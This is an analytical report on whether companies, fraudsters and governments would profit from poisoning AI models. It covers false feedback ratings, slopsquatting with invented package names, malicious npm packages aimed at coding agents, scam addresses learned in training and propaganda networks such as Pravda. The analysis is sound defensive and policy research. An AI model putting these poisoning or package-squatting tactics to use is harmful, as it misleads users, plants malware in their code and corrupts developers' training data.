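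The fake reviews raised ratings and sales, but only briefly. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, then fell after the recruiting stopped. Some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers, and other changes, such as price cuts, could have caused part of the increase. To isolate the effect of the fake reviews, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted a large number of reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period got a much smaller boost, and comparing them with the others confirmed that fake reviews raised sales. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study, but it took more than 100 days on average.

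Half of the sellers' recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. People who want a quick boost have little use for a chatbot that might change in several months, though they might be interested in one updated as often as Cursor's. But dishonest sellers would face fewer honest ratings on a chatbot than on Amazon. Amazon customers who felt cheated left one-star reviews on the same page, which helped to pull the rating back down. A person who regrets buying a mattress is unlikely to find the conversation in which a chatbot recommended it and press the thumbs-down button.

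The trade was certainly large, though one estimate of its size looks too high. An article by the same researchers on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website says that as many as 4.5 million sellers found reviewers through Facebook groups in a year. In their paper, they counted about 23 active groups a day with 568 requests in each, which comes to roughly 4.8 million requests a year. One seller can post many requests, so the number of sellers was probably much smaller.

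### A known brand, a grey-market seller and an agency

The payoff condition, which compares a campaign's expected return with its cost and expected penalty, gives very different results for different sellers. Unless stated otherwise, the inputs here come from the earlier mattress example, where the expected return was $12,000. The new figures are also assumptions.

Suppose first that the mattress company is a well-known brand. False ratings should work fairly well for it, because they most affect answers the chatbot already gives. But if there is a 1% chance that someone exposes the campaign, and exposure would cost the company $5 million in penalties and lost business, the expected loss is $50,000, or four times the return. The company should therefore not run even the $530 campaign. A similar risk may explain why He and colleagues found almost no known brands buying reviews, though they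 point out that such brands might have used more private channels.

The result is different for a company whose customers are worth more. Suppose a well-known database company wants coding models to choose its product. If the models make 100,000 such choices a month and each new customer brings in $4,000, the expected return is $120,000, which would cover the same penalty and the larger campaign.

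A grey-market peptide seller has much less to lose from being caught. *The sloppification of peptides* (Stanley, 2026) describes how easily anyone can now make a convincing website for such a business with AI coding tools. A seller caught cheating could presumably open another under a new name, so the expected penalty may be close to zero. However, false ratings would do little for a brand that the chatbot has barely seen. If people ask 100,000 relevant questions a month, poisoning adds the brand to 1% of the answers, and each customer is worth $100, the expected return is $600, which leaves $70 after the cheapest campaign. The seller may also have changed its name before the next model comes out, and in the meantime it can buy forum posts for a few dollars.

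An agency can spread the cost of accounts and planning over many clients. In the larger campaign, the accounts cost $2,600 and the labour of rating costs $8,000. Planning might double the total to $21,200, far more than one mattress company could expect to earn. If 20 clients share the accounts and planning, each would spend about $8,660. Each client's campaign would then bring in $3,340 more than it cost, before any penalties.

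The savings depend on reusing the same accounts for every client. If each account submits ten ratings for each of 20 clients, it submits 200 in all, and a developer would remove most of the savings by limiting how many ratings it counts from one account. A developer that identified the accounts could also discover all 20 clients at once, so well-known brands might refuse to share accounts with other clients.

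Agencies also have the advantage that clients usually pay them whether or not the work succeeds. An agency that charges $5,000 a month for three months collects $15,000 and spends $8,660. It makes a profit of $6,340, even though its client has paid $3,000 more than the campaign is likely to return. Such an agency could keep a poisoning campaign going for years without changing a model, if clients could not tell. This is plausible, since many of the marketers in the Typeface survey use tactics that they themselves call overhyped, according to Rijo.

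### Pushing a rival down

A company could also try to make a chatbot stop recommending a competitor. He et al. explain why sellers on Amazon would rarely use fake reviews to attack a rival. The attacker has to pay full price for the rival's product to review it, and the customers the rival loses may go to other sellers instead of the attacker. Earlier studies of hotels and restaurants found signs of such attacks, so whether they are worthwhile depends on the market.

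Pressing thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer takes no more effort than pressing thumbs-up, but the benefit of hurting a rival is still shared among all its competitors. Suppose there are ten mattress companies of the same size, and one loses 500 sales a month because another runs a poisoning campaign against it. If the other nine, including the attacker, split those sales equally, the attacker gains about 56. It would have gained 500 by putting the same effort into promoting its own mattress. In a market with only two companies, the attacker would gain nearly all of the lost sales.

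With preference tuning, an attacker might find it easier to make a chatbot recommend a famous rival less often than to make it recommend an unknown company more often, because the chatbot will keep mentioning the famous brand and the attacker can rate those answers badly. But a chatbot that stops recommending the best-known brand will probably recommend the next best-known, so an obscure company's attack would benefit another company. The company with the strongest motive is therefore the second-largest in a market that two companies dominate.

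That company would also be the first suspect. A large rival may already pay for software that tracks its mentions, and would notice if they suddenly fell. It could complain to the developer, and unlike most people misled by a false recommendation, it would have the money and motive to sue. Evidence from actual campaigns also points towards self-promotion, since in every example Microsoft published, companies praised themselves without criticising a competitor.

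### Law, measurement and advertising

Legal risk matters most to companies that regulators can reach. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from buying or selling fake consumer reviews, and courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. At that rate, 100 fake reviews could in theory cost a company $5 million, the loss assumed for the known brand above. The FTC had already brought its first case against the practice in February 2019, against a weight-loss supplement company that had bought reviews on Amazon (He et al.).

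The rule covers some methods more clearly than others. A paid Reddit post by someone pretending to be a customer closely resembles a fake review. It is less clear whether the rule covers a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, because other consumers never see it. A company that submitted thousands of them from fake accounts would probably still break the developer's terms of service and might face a claim for deception. American law also does little to deter sellers in other countries, and most of the Amazon sellers that He and colleagues could trace were in China.

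Developers may also face legal pressure. 404 Media mentions a German court ruling that Google can be liable for the content of its AI search summaries. If other courts agree, developers could lose money over planted recommendations and would have more reason to look for them.

A marketing department also has to justify its spending, which is difficult even for ordinary GEO. MediaPost's *AI Optimization Platform Adds Semrush Data To Boost Brand Visibility* (2026) says the trade lacks a mature way of measuring results. Hunt (2026), in *Is GEO Visibility Delivering Business Value*, argues that a brand can appear in many AI answers and still fail to get onto buyers' shortlists. An agency that plants a page can at least show its client a citation, but it would have no such proof that poisoning had worked. Careful clients would therefore refuse to pay for poisoning, though less careful ones might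 keep a useless campaign going.

Companies can also buy advertising inside a chatbot. Search Engine Land reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT's advertising service had added automated bidding, which suggests it had moved beyond a simple trial. An advertiser doesn't have to wait for a new model or hide what it is doing. In the mattress example, the larger poisoning campaign costs $10,600 for an expected 300 extra sales, or about $35 each. If advertisements can produce a sale for less than that, the company should buy them instead. Advertisements probably wouldn't match the smaller campaign, which costs less than $2 a sale, but they carry almost none of the risk.

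Other sellers can't substitute advertising for manipulation as easily. A business that sells unapproved drugs would probably have trouble getting its advertisements accepted. When a coding agent chooses a database unsupervised, nobody is there to see an advertisement. And some companies will want a recommendation that looks independent, although the consumers in Kantar's survey were cautious about those too. Advertising therefore reduces the temptation most for known consumer brands, which already had the strongest reasons to stay honest. Selling advertisements also gives OpenAI a financial reason to look for poisoning, since a company that can get recommendations by cheating has less need to buy advertisements.

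### Has any company aimed at the weights?

There is no public evidence that a company has deliberately tried to change a model's weights to sell its products, but there might not be any even if one had. Anyone can find a planted Reddit post or a suspicious button, whereas only the developer can see the ratings it receives, and it may not want to disclose that someone has manipulated them.

PPC Land points out that AI companies have already collected older r/biohackers threads for training, so the peptide sellers may have influenced models' weights without trying to.

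Marketers may soon have a reason to influence models' training data on purpose. Rijo reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. In 21 of them, ChatGPT's first web search included a brand the user hadn't mentioned. Brands named in ChatGPT's searches appeared in the final answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that were only in the pages it found. The sample is small, and famous brands would probably have done better anyway. But ChatGPT searched for those names before it had read any pages, so they most likely came from its weights. If so, planting pages for the chatbot to find is a poorer substitute for influencing its weights than it seems, because the weights help determine which pages it looks for. An agency that wanted to exploit this would need its client's name to appear often in the next model's training data, and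 it could start by buying more of the Reddit posts it already sells.

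## Would fraudsters do it?

Fraudsters have no brand to protect, and someone who steals bank logins is already breaking the law under a false name. Manipulating a chatbot therefore adds little to *E*, the expected penalty that deters known companies. Fraudsters may also already have the accounts they need. The spammers who voted for their own mail used accounts they had broken into, and a gang with thousands of stolen or bulk-bought accounts could do the same with a chatbot. That would save $2,600 in the $10,600 campaign of false ratings. Automating the ratings might save much of the other $8,000, but the accounts would behave alike and so be easier to detect.

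Fraudsters also keep the whole gain, as those spammers did. If a chatbot sends someone to a fake bank page, only the owner of that page gets that person's password.

Under the payoff condition, a campaign breaks even when the number of changed answers equals its cost divided by *p* × *s* × *m*. The mattress company, with a one in five chance of success (*p*), one sale per 100 changed answers (*s*) and $40 profit per sale (*m*), would need 132,500 changed answers to recover $10,600. With the same cost and the same guesses for *p* and *s*, a thief who takes $2,500 from each victim would need 2,120.

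### False login pages

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports how often AI search tools link to malicious sites. In June 2026 Netcraft, which sells services for finding and removing phishing sites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and shops, wording the questions as an ordinary customer would. The tools gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 50 answers (1.7%) included a malicious link, and 0.28% of all the links were malicious. Perplexity returned more malicious links than any other tool. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page. When asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store, one tool recommended a fake shop.

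The tools found these pages by searching the web, so the results don't show whether anyone has changed a model's weights. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports an earlier test in which models in the GPT-4.1 family suggested 97 domains for logging in to 50 brands, and 33 of them did not belong to the brand. Most of those 33 were unregistered or inactive, so a criminal could have claimed them but apparently had not. By 2026 the tools were linking to sites that criminals were already running. Netcraft expects attackers to put more effort into GEO than into registering addresses that models invent.

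A stolen bank password is worth much less than the money in the account. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who accept a transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts blocking the transfers. A gang that is short of mules gains little from extra passwords, whether it gets them through a chatbot or an email.

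If a gang makes $200 from the average victim, it would need 26,500 changed answers to recover $10,600. Suppose 100,000 people a month ask the chatbot for one bank's login page, and the false page lasts a week before browsers block it or the host removes it, which is long for a phishing site. Only about 23,000 people would ask in that week, so the gang would lose money even if the chatbot sent all of them to the false page. The model might keep giving out the address for months, but the page would no longer collect passwords. An attacker would also struggle to teach the model the address with false ratings, which work best on answers the model already gives.

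At the rate Netcraft measured, a malicious link would reach about 400 of those 23,000 people through search. If four of them lost $200 each, criminals would make $800. That is a small sum, but a page costs little to put up, and they can replace it if it is taken down.

### Packages that models invent

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish on free registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, a criminal can publish malware under one of the invented names and wait for a programmer to follow the model's suggestion.

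Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In the November revision, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Smaller models that run on a programmer's own computer vary more. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found invented packages in 0–10% of routine coding tasks and 40–73% of tasks designed to provoke them.

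Slopsquatting needs no change to the weights, because it exploits mistakes that models already make. Churilov estimates that collecting the invented names would cost about $1,160, and registering them is free. If one suggestion in 100 led to a $2,500 theft, the criminal would recover the cost after 47 suggestions. The average name on the shared list came up about once in 7,700 answers, so this would take around 360,000 answers to similar questions, which popular coding tools could probably produce quickly. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers used the same idea to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

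### Packages written for coding agents

Criminals have also tried to make coding agents choose packages that do exist. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a group linked to North Korea. The group published useful cryptocurrency packages that contained no malware themselves but depended on other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the group released a replacement the same day. Over seven months, the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

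The researchers suspected that the group had written the documentation for coding agents, because it was full of boasts about how well the packages worked. They found two projects that had adopted a bait package. One belonged to a bot that had launched its own cryptocurrency, and the other was a trading program to which Claude Opus had helped add the package. Two victims are few for seven months' work, but there may be others, and the money in a single full wallet could pay for the whole campaign.

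The group didn't need to change a model's weights for any of this, and Pezo points out that attackers can test such a lure on a model before releasing it. Attackers are also gaining other routes. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in documentation for AI agents on 120 domains. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports Amazon's warning that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based coding systems.

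### Scam addresses already in the weights

Cryptocurrency scams provide the best evidence that text written by fraudsters gets into models' weights. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, collected 28,570 working pages from two databases of scam sites. They had language models write ordinary programming requests based on what the pages offered, then gave the requests to four models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting code contained a malicious address, which the models must have learned in training because they had no access to web search. Programmers in general would see a lower rate, because the researchers built the requests around known scams. Seven newer models produced malicious code in 12.9–47.3% of cases, but the researchers tested them only on 1,377 requests that had already led all four earlier models to produce it.

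Most of these scammers may have been writing for people, not for AI training. One campaign looks more deliberate. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a cryptocurrency trading site. The program sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fake service called SolanaApis, and within 30 minutes the wallet had lost about $2,500. Chen and colleagues report that the attackers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use. At least five people had copied the malicious code into their own projects. Netcraft found dozens of code repositories promoting the service, under accounts with detailed profiles and a credible coding history. It concluded that the attacker had designed them to get into AI training data. But Netcraft inferred this motive from how the accounts looked, and the same accounts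 would have helped to fool human readers and search tools.

This case weakens the argument that a scam will disappear before a new model can learn it. The fake service was still running in August 2025 under a slightly different address. Chen and colleagues also found scam sites that had probably been active for more than a year without appearing in the databases. A bank has the money and the motive to hunt for copies of its login page, but pump.fun had no official service of this kind for anyone to compare with the fake. The thieves also did not need money mules, since nobody can reverse an ordinary cryptocurrency transfer. A fraud that lasts a year and brings in $2,500 per victim could still be running when a new model arrives.

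### Insecure code

Hillel and colleagues showed that false ratings can teach a model to write code that skips a security check, but a fraudster would find it hard to profit from this. Unlike a malicious package, which sends what it steals to the attacker, an insecure program sends nothing, so the fraudster has to find it. Any other criminal who finds it can exploit it too.

Herley shows that the cost of searching for targets can quickly use up the profit. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Code that skips the check when connecting to a website is harder still to exploit, because the attacker also has to intercept the program's traffic. If only one changed answer in 10,000 led to a $2,500 theft, the fraudster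 would need 212,000 changed answers to recover $10,600, before paying for the search. The coding habits that ratings change most easily are therefore of little use to most thieves.

### False news about an asset

A fraudster could also buy a little-traded share or cryptocurrency, get a chatbot to repeat false good news about it, and sell when the price rises. The gain would depend on how much the fraudster owned. Suppose the fraudster holds $50,000 of a token, and $100,000 of new purchases would raise its price by 20%. If one person in 100 believes the chatbot and spends $500, the chatbot would have to repeat the news to 20,000 people within a few days, before the early buyers sell. The fraudster would make at most $10,000, or $2,000 on average if the chance of success is one in five. Other owners of the token would gain too, without paying for the campaign.

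Timing is a bigger problem here than in phishing. An outsider doesn't know when the next model will come out and would have to hold the token until then while its price moved for other reasons, whereas a fraudster who plants an article can choose the day. False ratings also mostly failed to make a model state invented financial news without prompting. People asking about recent news will often get an answer based on a web search.

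Someone who created a token and still owns most of it has a better motive, because a model that describes the token favorably for a long time would help them sell it gradually. This is closer to a company promoting a product than to a trader moving a price. No public case appears to involve anyone poisoning a model's weights for either purpose.

### Coding tools that update within hours

Coding tools with short update cycles are the most likely exception. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a malicious package could still be online when the new weights came out. The attacker could check the result by asking the model for code and seeing which packages it used. Programs often handle passwords and wallet keys, so one victim can be worth thousands of dollars. False ratings might also be better at promoting a package the model sometimes suggests than a bank address that has never appeared in its training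 data.

But honest users would keep correcting the model. Suppose it handles 100,000 relevant requests a month, and poisoning adds the package to 5% of the answers for three days before other users' feedback reverses the change. Under the same assumptions as before, those 500 changed answers would bring an expected return of $2,500, enough to cover a $530 campaign but not a $10,600 one. The developer could also discard training examples that mention new or rarely used packages. Checking that the package exists would not be enough, because the attacker would have registered it, so Raj and Sahu also check its name and registry record for suspicious signs.

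There is no public evidence that criminals have tried to poison a coding model through its users' feedback. The known attempts used packages, documentation and public code, which also work on tools that never learn from their users.

### Why many feasible attacks stay rare

Criminals may see no reason to try manipulating a model, which is slow and uncertain, while simpler fraud still pays. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023 (APWG, 2026). Phishing grew by 10.1% in the second quarter.

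Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why most internet users escape harm even though so many take poor precautions. They answer that an attack on a large population has to make money on average, counting the attempts that fail. In their example, 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and an attacker can automatically discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. Finding out a million dogs' names costs more than that account is worth, even though robbing that one person looks easy.

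Poisoning a model has an advantage over guessing passwords, because one campaign reaches all the model's users without extra work for each one. Florêncio and Herley's other explanation, that criminals pass over a profitable attack when they have a better one, applies more directly. For example, researchers found a way around the PIN check on European bank cards, but thieves had little need for it because European shops also accepted American cards without that protection. Similarly, fraudsters have less reason to target a model's weights when they can use planted pages and invented package names.

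This reasoning doesn't rule out patient criminals. The group that ReversingLabs tracked spent about six months developing a single package, and whoever built SolanaApis kept it going for most of a year. Both could earn something while they waited because people and coding agents could find their work immediately, whereas a campaign of false ratings earns nothing until the model changes.

An accident in Churilov's research gives some idea of how many criminals take up a new method, even a cheap one. The list of package names that all the models invented was public by mistake from April to November 2026. Anyone could have registered many of them for free, but only one of the 104 names on the revised list gained a package in that time, and the package was empty. Invented names that had never been public gained packages at about the same rate (24 of 2,178). However, the comparison could have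 detected only a large effect, and few people may have seen the list. At least one of the 24 packages contained malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

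## Would governments and political campaigns do it?

A government might manipulate a chatbot to get foreigners to support its war, accept its claim to a piece of land or think better of its leaders. Governments spend public money and election campaigns spend donations, so neither has to earn back what it spends. A government can also wait years for a result, which few thieves or grey-market sellers can do.

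The payoff condition still applies if a single value, *v*, replaces the sales rate times the profit (*s* × *m*). For the mattress company, each changed answer was worth 40 cents on average. For a government, *v* is the most it would pay to change one answer. No government publishes that figure, but what governments pay for other kinds of persuasion gives a rough idea.

The potential audience is large. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterm elections. Attackers also have more reason to target a model's weights on political subjects than on shopping, because chatbots search the web less often when they explain history or politics.

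### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of websites that republish pro-Russian material. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites, most of them aimed at particular countries, from Estonia to South Sudan. Software copies all of the sites' articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them and posts them across the network.

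To estimate the volume, the researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The average was 213 per site, which they scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site alone published over half the articles in the sample. It is probably too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten combined.

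The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were most likely meant for software, including the programs that collect training data, and called the technique "LLM grooming". It pointed out that the sites had no search function, their pages scrolled badly, and some of the translations were garbled. This is weak evidence, because cheap automated websites are often unpleasant to read whoever they are for. The project also cited the timing, dating the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in its report puts the founding in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers offered two other explanations. The operators may want journalists and Wikipedia editors to pick up their articles, or they may hope that people will believe a claim after seeing it in many places.

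There is better evidence that people close to Russian operations have had the idea. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* links Dougan to Storm-1516, an operation separate from Pravda that Russian military intelligence helped to finance. His remark therefore doesn't show what Pravda's operators intended, and he may have wanted to impress officials who could pay for such work.

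### Why the audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder, the questions covered 15 false stories the network had spread since 2022.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 cited the link as support for the claim.

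The choice of questions explains much of the difference. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard's report, five were about obscure details that only Pravda sites had covered, and three were about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 20 of 160 answers to the obscure questions, 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and none of the 96 answers about well-known claims. Still, even if all 21 bad answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate would be 13%, far below 33%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the other chatbots and stories NewsGuard tested or the way it scored answers. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, and that it did not publish its full list of questions.

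They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mostly unreliable ones. Their results are good evidence that Pravda had not influenced chatbots' answers in general, but much weaker evidence about intent, because a network that deliberately wrote about neglected subjects would produce the same pattern. The researchers accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, and according to Lawfare, some failures come from data voids and others from deliberate grooming. Either way, few people ask such obscure questions, so *N* in the payoff condition is small.

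Tests from 2026 also show that results depend on the questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, supplied by NewsGuard. The researchers asked six chatbots about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

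The British think tank Demos asked language models about stories from a single Russian group under EU sanctions. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), by the lead researcher, reports that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the group's purpose and another 30.9% discussed its claims without a warning about the source. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that Demos asked leading questions about made-up stories and did not show that Russia had designed the sites for AI.

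The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage, such as the false claim that Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village. Claude and Mistral repeated the claims in about 70% of answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

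| Test | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, from well known to very obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent stories from three countries | About 25% did not debunk it |
| Miller | Stories from one sanctioned group | 16.6% served the group's purpose |
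| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |

Some other figures measure different things. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate of false information rose from 18% to 35%, and NewsGuard's January 2026 test found a rate above 28%, but these tests covered false news of every kind. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, that found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers. That study measured how often chatbots cited state-aligned media, and a chatbot can cite a source to dispute it.

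None of these tests shows that Pravda has changed a model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web. Developers could block known propaganda sites from chatbots' searches, but many apparently haven't. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still gave users material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Blocking sites may also do little to stop chatbots from agreeing with false claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared from the results. About as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, though the sample was only 34.

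### What has reached the weights

Some state propaganda has got into models' training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, says this will almost certainly skew future models, which seems too confident. Even if one monthly crawl held all 40,000 articles, they would make up only 0.002% of its roughly two billion pages. Graf and colleagues measured a small lasting effect from a similar share of text, but in much smaller models. A developer that removes duplicates would also discard many of the articles, because the network keeps reposting the same ones.

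DFRLab could not test Pravda's effect directly, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, learned from text collected before most of the articles existed. It tested older propaganda instead. When the researchers entered the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. This shows that the model trained on the article, but not that a chatbot would repeat its claims to someone who asked about the laboratories.

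The model could not reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. The archive saved mostly empty pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, because of how the pages were built. But the model could reproduce a press release from China's state broadcaster that had reached the archive through sites linked to Glassbridge. The operators probably had little idea which of their pages a model would learn.

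The best evidence that states influence model weights concerns their control of the press at home. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies, including searches of open training data, training experiments and tests of commercial chatbots. They found that chatbots described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little press freedom. The tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones did. Larger models tend to memorise more of everything, so this may not mean that state media has gained influence.

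State media supplies much of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that it made up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Censorship has a similar effect by removing other views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model, explains that Russian law suppresses opposing opinions on some subjects, so Russian text tends to reflect the state's position. The model's developers filtered their Russian data for this reason.

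A government that censors its press can therefore shift a model's weights without any extra effort, even if it never thought about AI. But the change mostly reaches people who speak the government's language, and many of them already read the censored newspapers. To change answers in English, the government has to publish abroad.

### Israel's contracts

American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and disclose their contracts, and these disclosures provide the clearest record of a government paying to influence chatbots. Sludge (2025) reports that Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 and had a $6 million contract to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas until the end of the year.

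Most of the work was ordinary promotion. According to Responsible Statecraft, at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on services such as TikTok and YouTube, and the target was for the content to appear on someone's screen 50 million times a month. The firm also had to create websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which presumably means influencing how chatbots describe Israel. That wording would cover both the pages chatbots retrieve and the text they are trained on. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that Parscale confirmed the aim and defended the work as transparent.

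The contract has since grown to $46.5 million, according to Drop Site, which does not say how much of that pays for the chatbot work. Most of the websites get a few hundred visitors a month. When Drop Site asked the search tool Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites. The pages can therefore get into answers, but these examples don't show how often, or whether the answers would have been different without them. Each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material for Israel, so a developer could easily filter the sites out of its training data.

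Another Israeli-funded project was less open. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days, with no authors' names. Gizmodo identifies it as the Hanover Institute for Public Policy and reports that the advertising agency behind it was Piro, a subcontractor of Havas. Piro received nearly $1 million through Israeli government subcontracts. Half a million words is slightly more text than the smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiments. But in a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would make up a share of the training data about 150 times smaller than that dose did, even if every word survived filtering.

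The original contract gives a rough price for attention. If Clock Tower X met its target for three and a half months, Israel paid about 3.4 cents per impression. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a month about Israel, and the other inputs match the mattress example. Poisoning would then change 30,000 answers on average, after allowing for the four in five campaigns that fail. At 3.4 cents each, those answers would be worth about $1,000, which is more than the $530 cost of one campaign of false ratings but less than the $10,600 cost of the other.

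To justify the larger campaign, Israel would have to value a changed answer at 35 cents, about ten times as much as an impression. That seems possible, since someone who asks a question is probably more attentive than someone scrolling past a video. If the change lasted a year, a value of nine cents per changed answer would be enough. Even so, the cost would hardly matter to a government, because $46.5 million would pay for more than 4,000 of the larger campaigns.

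Israel also has a strong motive. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* cites a Gallup poll in which only 9% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported its military operations in Gaza. The work has continued well past the original end date. Clock Tower X (2026) filed another contract with Havas in June, and the U.S. Department of Justice was still receiving its promotional material in August. Nobody has published evidence that the campaign changed public opinion or a model's weights.

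### Election campaigns run out of time

An election campaign has much less reason to target the weights, because a change that arrives after the vote is useless to it. Suppose a candidate enters a race eight months before election day and starts planting web pages immediately. If the next major model comes out nine months later, it is too late to help. If it comes out after six months, the candidate gets at most two months of changed answers, and has little time to try something else if the poisoning has failed.

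False ratings could work faster. If a model were updated as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a campaign might have time for two or three attempts. But voters mostly ask about recent events, so planted pages would usually work better. Candidates can also buy advertisements and quickly see how people respond.

Only one candidate can win an election, so each has a reason to make the chatbot criticise the other, as in a market with two companies. But a candidate whom journalists caught cheating might lose the election over it. A party that expects to fight elections for decades may have more to gain than a single candidate, because it could benefit from a lasting change in how models describe its record. Parties may well hire GEO agencies as companies do, but the best-documented attempts to influence chatbots' political answers involve governments.

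Foreign governments can start much earlier than candidates. Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) found that Russian propagandists began targeting Armenia's government 14 months before the parliamentary election of June 2026. By November 2025 they had spread 18 false claims in nearly 14,000 posts and articles, with 45 million views, and some chatbots had repeated the claims. Fourteen months is long enough for text to get into a new model, though the chatbots could also have found these claims by searching. The views aren't evidence that anyone changed their vote, and CheckFirst (2026), a Finnish company that tracks such operations, titled its report on the election *Noise Without Effect*.

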